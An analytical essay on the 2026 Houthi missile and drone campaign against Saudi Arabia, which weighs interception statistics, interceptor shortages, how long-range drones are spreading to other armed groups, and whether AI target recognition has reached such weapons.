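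In early October, Yemeni government forces began a major offensive with Saudi support. Within about a week, Houthi strikes on Riyadh's international airport had killed at least 18 people and wounded more than 300, according to AsiaOne's *Iran-backed Houthis strike Saudi oil company Aramco's headquarters, officials say* (2026). Airlines cancelled thousands of flights across Saudi Arabia.

On the night of 13 October, an attack damaged Aramco's headquarters in Dhahran, on the Gulf coast. The Saudi energy ministry acknowledged a "limited fire" in an administrative building and reported no casualties (Azhari, El Dahan and AlaaElDin, *Saudi Aramco headquarters attacked, limited fire reported*, 2026). Two regional officials described more serious damage to the Associated Press, as cited by AsiaOne, saying that it affected the top three floors, including the chief executive's office. The Houthis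 had warned that they were aiming a ballistic missile at Dhahran, and the Saudi-led coalition said that it had intercepted one. Debris from the interception or a second missile could still have damaged the building.

The fighting continued into early December. On 5 December the coalition said that a Houthi ballistic missile had hit a pier at Farasan, an island port in the Red Sea, and caused limited damage. The Houthi-run health ministry said that strikes in Yemen that day had killed two people, but the Associated Press could not verify this, according to ABC News' *Saudi Arabia accuses Houthis of port attack, and other Mideast news* (2026). Cheriyan reported in *Saudi-led coalition launches response as Houthis threaten strikes targeting Riyadh* (2026) that the Houthis were threatening further strikes on Riyadh. Their conditions for peace were a comprehensive ceasefire, the reopening of airports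 and seaports, and renewed oil exports, according to Israel National News' *Houthis set conditions for ending hostilities with Saudi Arabia* (2026).

### How many weapons got through

In mid-October McNeil wrote in *Why Saudi Arabia has struggled to defend itself* (2026) that the kingdom "appeared helpless". Six weeks later Harding reported in *Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent of Houthi missiles* (2026) that Saudi defences had stopped 252 of 278 attacks in five months. Harding's newspaper, The National of Abu Dhabi, attributes the figures to an intelligence assessment "passed to" it, but its summary does not say who provided the assessment. The source may well have wanted to reassure people about Saudi defences.

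Both reports could be right. A rate of 252 in 278 is just under 91 per cent, but the other 26 attacks succeeded, and a few hits on an airport are enough to kill many people and ground flights. The rate in a single week could also have been much lower than the five-month average.

Weapons are more likely to get through when more are fired at once. If the figure of 252 out of 278 applies to individual weapons, and the chance of stopping each one is independent of the others, the chance of stopping all ten weapons in a salvo is (252/278)¹⁰, or about 37 per cent. The attackers then have about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. With 25 weapons, the number that Saudi Arabia counted in the 2019 attack on its oil plants, that chance rises to about 91 per cent.

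Both assumptions may be wrong. Harding's headline refers to missiles but the assessment refers to attacks, and an attack may involve several weapons. Interceptions are not independent if a salvo overwhelms a battery or the battery runs out of ammunition, because failed interceptions then cluster. For the same average interception rate, defenders would stop more salvos completely, but several weapons would tend to get through from each of the others.

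The underlying reports are also open to dispute. On 11 November the Houthis said that three cruise missiles fired at Riyadh airport had achieved their objectives, while the coalition said it had shot down three cruise missiles heading for the Riyadh region, according to Xinhua's *Yemen's Houthis claim missile, drone attacks on Riyadh airport, Saudi oil facility* (2026). If these were the same missiles, at least one side was wrong. Even a successful interception can cause harm, as when falling debris injured someone in Riyadh in October.

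### Interceptors and their cost

One explanation for the Saudi losses is a shortage of interceptors. Weapons and regional experts told Davison for *How are Yemen's Houthis attacking Saudi Arabia so effectively?* (2026) that the Iran war had depleted stocks. Experts quoted in CBS News' *Saudi Arabia spends billions on its military* (2026) also pointed to shortages, along with geography and changing Houthi tactics.

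The scale of Iran's attacks makes an interceptor shortage plausible. Saudi Arabia shot down at least 438 drones and 36 missiles in roughly the first three weeks, according to Arab News' *439 drones, 36 missiles*, a tally of official Saudi statements. At two Patriot interceptors per missile, Saudi Arabia would have needed only 72, but the United Arab Emirates, which faced 329 missiles by 17 March, would have needed 658. Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 of the newest Patriot interceptors to all its customers in 2025. Even if Saudi Arabia still had plenty of interceptors, it would have had to compete with its neighbours and the United States for replacements.

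The interception rate shows no decline, however. In 2021 an American diplomatic spokesperson, quoted by Crisis Group, said that Saudi Arabia had stopped some 90 per cent of more than 375 cross-border attacks that year. If the 2021 and 2026 rates are both roughly right, the defences were about as successful in 2026 as before the Iran war. Interceptors could still have been scarce if commanders kept up the rate by using reserves or leaving less important places undefended. But the comparison suggests that the Houthis' choice of targets and the power of their weapons may explain more of the damage than a lack of interceptors.

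Breaking Defense's *Saudi Air Defense Stops Most Houthi Strikes* (2021) judged that Saudi air defences had succeeded "admirably but at a high cost". The newest Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, according to American budget documents. There is no reliable public price for a Houthi drone, but common estimates for Iran's Shahed-136, a comparable one-way attack drone, run from $20,000 to $50,000. At those prices, one interceptor costs the same as 80 to 200 drones.

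That ratio exaggerates the attackers' advantage. Air forces can shoot down drones with guns or guided rockets that cost tens of thousands of dollars, and need Patriots mainly for ballistic missiles, which cost the Houthis much more than drones do. It can also make sense to spend $4 million to protect an airport terminal full of people. The number of interceptors may limit defenders more than the price, since a rich country can find money faster than a factory can raise output.

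### How self-sufficient the Houthis are

Davison's experts also said that Iran had helped the Houthis reach "near self-sufficiency" in producing and using advanced weapons. In Ynet's *Iran builds underground missile factories in Yemen*, Israeli security officials had similarly described a self-sufficient industry that was moving underground. According to the headline, however, Iran was building the factories, which somewhat undercuts the claim of self-sufficiency.

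The best evidence for this is that the Houthis kept up their attacks for five months in 2026, while Iran was at war. But they could have done so with weapons they already had. In *How much firepower do Yemen's Houthis still possess?*, an analysis in the Saudi newspaper Arab News, Gornall (2026) writes that they still have a large stockpile of long-range weapons, even after coalition strikes on their launchers, factories and stores.

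The National (2026) pointed out that the labelled missile kits seized in 2025 also count against full self-sufficiency. Davison says the Houthis have learned to "assemble" their own weapons, which they could do while relying on imported parts. They would show that they could do without Iran only if they were still firing new missiles after a long interruption of supplies.

### What the 2026 strikes imply about 2019

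Dhahran is about 60 km from Abqaiq, so the Houthis can now reach the area around the oil plant they claimed to have hit in 2019. This does little to support that claim, because the range estimates that cast doubt on it were for the types of weapon found in 2019. The more recent evidence of Houthi reach involves different weapons: a ballistic missile that the Houthis said they were aiming at Dhahran, and the modified Samad drone that hit Tel Aviv.

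The Panel's argument that the Houthis lacked the skill for the 2019 attack looks slightly weaker, because they have since shown that they can plan complicated long-range attacks. But they had seven more years of training and practice by 2026, and their claim to have carried out the 2019 attack remains improbable.

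## Whether other armed groups could do the same, and with how much autonomy

Iran supplied much of what lets the Houthis strike targets more than 1,000 km away, but long range alone does not require a state's help. In 2003 Maynard Hill, an American builder of model aircraft, flew a 5 kg plane about 3,000 km from Newfoundland to Ireland. The flight took nearly 39 hours and used less than a gallon of fuel.

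Flights like this are one reason some terrorism researchers regard the Houthis as an early example of long-range drone use that will spread to other groups. Commercial drones fly farther and carry more than they did ten years ago, and new power sources should extend their range further. Long-range attacks also appeal to extremists because they can strike across a border without getting anyone past the guards, may be able to hide who was responsible, and can frighten people who thought they were out of reach. The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, set a precedent when it turned shop-bought quadcopters into small bombers and other groups soon copied it.

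The same researchers expect few groups to take up long-range attacks at first. Most armed groups fight enemies close to home, and guns and bombs are cheaper and more reliable. A long-range drone needs skilled builders and test flights that outsiders may notice, and the more explosive it carries, the less fuel it can carry. Hill had a team of experts and still lost four aircraft before one got across, and that aircraft carried no warhead. In 2017 Owen West, the nominee to oversee special operations at the Pentagon, warned that armed groups would have drones able to cross the Atlantic in about five years, but nine years later no group is publicly known to have attempted a crossing.

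### What the Houthis had that others lack

The opposing argument is that the Houthis were unusually lucky. They had a state sponsor, territory where they could hide workshops, a coast where smugglers could land parts, customs revenue, and army missile crews who defected to them in 2014. UN experts quoted by Dawn in 2024 said that foreign arms, money and training by Iran's Quds Force had transformed the Houthis from "a localised armed group with limited capabilities" into a powerful military organisation. By September 2026 the Houthis also controlled the Bab el-Mandeb strait, the southern entrance to the Red Sea, according to Cyprus Mail's *How Yemen's Houthis went from a small mountain militia* (2026).

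If a group needs all of these advantages, hardly any other group can do what the Houthis have done. But some advantages may matter much more than others, and groups that had only a few of them provide a rough test of which ones do.

| Group | State sponsor | Longest documented drone range | Payload | Source of the drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houthis | Iran | About 2,600 km, to Tel Aviv in 2024 | About 18 kg on the standard Samad-3 | Iranian designs, assembled in Yemen |
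| Iraqi militia linked to Kataib Hezbollah | Iran | About 1,000 km, towards the United Arab Emirates in 2022 | Not published | Probably Iran |
| Islamic State | None | 8 km, for a prototype that it never used | Grenade-sized bombs on its quadcopters | Shops and its own workshops |

The Iraqi case suggests that a group can launch a long-range drone attack without all the advantages the Houthis had. In February 2022 the Emirates intercepted three drones that had apparently taken off from southern Iraq, far enough away to count as a long-range attack. A group calling itself the True Promise Brigades claimed the attack, and researchers consider it a front for Kataib Hezbollah, an Iran-backed militia. Kataib Hezbollah had not captured a capital or inherited a national missile force, as the Houthis had.

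At its height the Islamic State governed cities, taxed millions of people, captured army depots and ran large weapons workshops, but no state supplied it. It tried to build fast drones with jet engines but is not known to have struck anything with them. In 2023 a British court convicted Mohamad al-Bared, a doctoral student, of designing the 8 km prototype for the group.

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that overthrew Syria's government in December 2024, also had territory and revenue, and had made its own drones since 2019. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites reports that Ukraine sent HTS about 150 small drones and 20 experienced operators, although according to the same reports, this help played only a modest role. HTS took Damascus without a long-range campaign, which supports the point that groups with local enemies have little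 use for one.

These cases suggest that a sponsor matters more than territory or money, but the sample is very small. The Islamic State was also under heavy bombing and reached its peak when commercial parts were less capable, so a similar group might do better now.

States other than Iran could also sponsor such groups. In May 2025 drones struck Port Sudan, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest known positions of the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. The army blamed the group and accused the United Arab Emirates of arming it, which the Emirates deny. If the army is right, long-range drones have already spread beyond Iran's allies, but the group got them from another state rather than on the open market.

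### Why ballistic missiles should spread more slowly

The engine, navigation and airframe of a long-range drone have civilian counterparts, so a group with a good design can make or buy much of the drone, as the Houthis do. The resulting weapon has limits. The drone that hit Tel Aviv took some 16 hours to get there, according to ACLED, which gave Israel's defences a long time to find it. Its warhead was also small, and drones with small warheads do the most damage to things that burn or break easily, such as fuel tanks.

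Ballistic missiles carry warheads of hundreds of kilograms and arrive within minutes, but they depend on large rocket motors, which have no comparable civilian market. The Houthis probably still import theirs after a decade of Iranian help.

The Houthis' results show how hard long-range missiles are to use. Israel told the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen that the Houthis fired 101 ballistic missiles at it between September 2024 and early July 2025. Israel intercepted 57 of them, 38 failed and four struck, which leaves two unexplained. Israel has reasons to play down Houthi successes, but even a somewhat lower failure rate would be high for a group with foreign advisers and years of practice. A group without that help or experience would presumably do worse.

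Iran also armed Hezbollah, which had around 400 long-range missiles in 2023, by Israeli estimates, and could reach anywhere in Israel. No armed group is publicly known to have built a comparable ballistic missile without a state's help, so the spread of these missiles depends mostly on what governments hand over or lose control of. The spread of the best drones also depends mostly on governments, but less so each year.

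### What the Houthis have passed on

If other armed groups mainly lack a sponsor, it matters whether the Houthis could become one. The UN Panel's 2025 report describes growing Houthi cooperation with two Sunni jihadist groups, al-Shabaab in Somalia and al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), which is based in Yemen and previously fought the Houthis.

In 2024, al-Shabaab approached the Houthis for "advanced weapons and training", according to UN monitors quoted in ISS Today's *Houthis in Somalia*. Its requests included help buying anti-aircraft weapons and drones, according to Shehadi (2026) in *Houthis increase smuggling networks in African conflicts*. Somali forces have since seized drones and explosives on their way from Yemen.

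The UN Panel's most detailed evidence comes from a Somali man who confessed to acting as a go-between. He named two Houthi engineers who had travelled to the Somali town of Jilib to teach bomb-making, drone modification and weapon maintenance. He also described arranging for nearly 400 Somalis to travel to Houthi territory for military and ideological training. The Panel found that material in his possession supported his account.

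Much of the other evidence comes from Somali officials and unnamed sources. Somalia's government is at war with al-Shabaab and benefits when foreign partners see the group as part of a regional threat. A prisoner's confession also deserves caution. But the seizures and supporting documents make it hard to dismiss the relationship as invented.

RANE's *The Outlook for Cooperation Between Yemen's Houthis and Somalia's al Shabaab* (2025) says the types of drone sold to al-Shabaab are unknown but probably better than anything the group could otherwise get. The UN Panel judged that al-Shabaab could use drones for surveillance and was trying, with Houthi help, to learn to attack with them, which is far short of being able to hit a refinery in another country.

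AQAP has gone further, carrying out drone attacks in southern Yemen since May 2023, apparently with Houthi training and logistical support, according to ACLED. The UN Panel's sources also described AQAP members receiving training and medical treatment in Houthi areas. These attacks were also local, and no public investigation has found that the Houthis transferred long-range drones or ballistic missiles to either group.

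Somali groups offer the Houthis smuggling help and information about shipping in return for weapons and expertise, according to ACLED's *Regional power struggles fuel simmering tensions across Red Sea*. *Looking West*, a study of the Houthis' links with the Horn of Africa, argues that the Houthis want money and supplies that do not depend on Iran. AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf, thinks the network adds to Iranian support without replacing it, since many of the smuggled weapons come from Iran.

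AGSI's view implies a limit on what the Houthis can pass on. They can teach people to fly and adapt small drones without giving up much, but they need to keep the guidance systems and missile motors they can get.

### How Houthi weapons find their targets

So far, the spread of these weapons has let armed groups strike from farther away. Autonomous targeting would be a separate step, and most Houthi weapons do not select their own targets.

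| Houthi weapon | How it reaches the target | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Samad drones, land-attack cruise missiles and most ballistic missiles | Flies to coordinates loaded before launch | The exact target |
| Small front-line drones | An operator steers by video | The exact target, until the last moment |
| Anti-ship missiles | Flies to where the ship should be, then uses a seeker | The intended ship |
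| The 358, or Saqr, anti-aircraft missile | Circles an area until its sensors detect an aircraft, according to published descriptions | The area and the time |

The first two rows are easy to classify because a person chooses the target and the weapon or its operator carries out that choice. Seekers are harder to classify. A simple seeker reacts to a radar echo or a heat source without identifying the object it comes from. If two ships are close together, the missile may lock on to the wrong one and, in a sense, "select" a target by mistake.

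The 358 comes closest to autonomous target selection. A crew can launch it without picking out a particular aircraft, and the missile attacks what its sensors find. That meets a broad definition of the term, but militaries have had weapons that react to a simple signal, such as naval mines, for decades. The concern about AI is with software that can distinguish a tanker from a ferry, or a soldier from a farmer, and act on the difference.

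No public investigation has documented recognition software in a Houthi weapon. That is limited evidence that the weapons lack it, because the UN Panel had no arms specialist when it prepared its 2025 report. A later UN report described satellite navigation, sensors, data links, processors and flight controllers in Houthi weapons, many of them commercial products, according to a summary by the Yemeni news agency Khabar, *تقرير فريق الخبراء الأممي* (2026). Those parts are consistent with weapons that follow coordinates or an operator's commands. The processors could also have run recognition software, but their presence does not show that they did.

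Better accuracy against ships does not prove autonomy. The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities* suggests that the Houthis' ballistic missiles could not hit moving ships before September 2025, when the strike on the Minervagracht may have been a breakthrough. But the Houthis said they used a cruise missile in that attack, and a cruise missile could hit a moving ship with an ordinary seeker.

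### Image recognition in other wars

The clearest evidence of onboard recognition comes from Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues note that the Lancet, a Russian one-way attack drone, carries a computer module for recognising targets in the last part of its flight.

In June 2025 Ukrainian officials described a Russian-built version of the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 with a thermal camera and a small computer of the type that runs image-recognition software. That hardware does not show how much the software decided in flight. Ukrainian investigators have also found video links on Russian-built Shaheds that would let a human operator choose the target.

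In 2025, Ukraine had its own systems that let one operator designate a target while a group of drones coordinated the attack. Kempkey and colleagues reported in August 2026 that nobody had yet observed swarms selecting and attacking targets in operational use without any human input.

The Houthis could benefit from Russia's improvements if these reached them through Iran. Kempkey and colleagues write that Iran uses lessons from the Shaheds in Ukraine to improve the systems it gives the Houthis and Hezbollah. However, the source they cite dates from November 2022, well before the Ukrainian reports of recognition hardware. The route exists, but there is no public evidence that this particular technology has reached the Houthis through it.

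Other armed groups have mainly acquired human skills. Members of Latin American drug cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly small attack drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and to 260 in the first half of 2023 alone. This growth came before the reports of infiltration, so training in Ukraine cannot be shown to have caused it. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that skills are spreading from war zones but that AI capabilities have not yet been seen doing so. Extremists have used AI in other ways, notably chatbots to help plan attacks, but these uses do not enable a weapon to choose its target.

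### What recognition software would change

Recognition software would help most where a weapon now depends on an outside signal. Defenders can jam satellite navigation, but a drone that compares its camera images with stored ones is less likely to get lost. Defenders can also jam the radio link to an operator, or the drone may fly out of its range. Software that takes over near the target makes that link less important.

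Automating the final approach would also reduce the need for skilled operators. Steering a small drone into a moving vehicle takes practice, and each pilot can usually handle only one drone at a time. If software did this steering, a group could use more drones with fewer trained people, and losing experienced pilots would hurt it less.

Recognition software would add less to the attacks that made the Houthis famous. Fixed coordinates are usually enough to hit oil tanks and airport terminals, so recognition would mainly help against jamming. It would be more useful against moving ships, but a camera cannot show who owns a ship or where it is going, so the software would not have kept the Houthis from hitting the Star Iris.

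Software also does not supply an engine, explosives or a launch site, or hide a workshop from air strikes. It does not make a drone with a range of 8 km fly farther. For a group like al-Shabaab, better recognition software would make local attacks more dangerous long before it made distant ones possible. A group with a sponsor, by contrast, already has the range and may lack the things that software can replace.

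### The argument about AI risk

Research on AI and war has concentrated on the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether smaller wars could matter nearly as much for catastrophic risk as wars between great powers. They treat the risk from terrorism as the product of three factors: how often groups attempt a catastrophic attack, how often they succeed, and how much harm a successful attack does.

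They think skills from war zones probably raise the success rate but are unlikely to raise the number of attempts, because training makes people more capable without giving them a new motive. An increase in severity becomes a "realistic possibility" only if AI capabilities start to spread by the same routes. They offer these as judgements about direction and warn readers not to infer that the effects are large.

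The Houthi record only partly fits the claim about motives. ACLED points out that the Houthis had suitable drones for years before they attacked Yemen's own oil exports in October 2022, when talks over oil revenue were failing. What had changed was their motive. But they could hardly have tried to hit Tel Aviv without a weapon that could reach it. So better technology may well also increase attempts at long-range attacks, and the three factors are less separate than they are in the model.

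The paper finds little support for assuming that smaller wars matter far less than great-power conflict, either as a cause of escalation or as a source of terrorism. But it does not estimate the risk from great-power war, so it cannot establish how large the gap is. It also suggests that armies under pressure might deploy AI systems they cannot reliably control, which it describes as the most speculative part of its argument. The whole argument depends on armed groups and smaller states getting access to capable AI, and the paper does not try to forecast when that might happen.

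*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Miles Brundage and colleagues in February 2018, predicted that within about five years terrorists would put commercial drones to new uses and AI would let unskilled attackers do what had previously taken skill. The first prediction has held up well, but the second has been slower to come true for weapons. The cartels still sent people to learn to fly drones, and al-Shabaab asked the Houthis for teachers.
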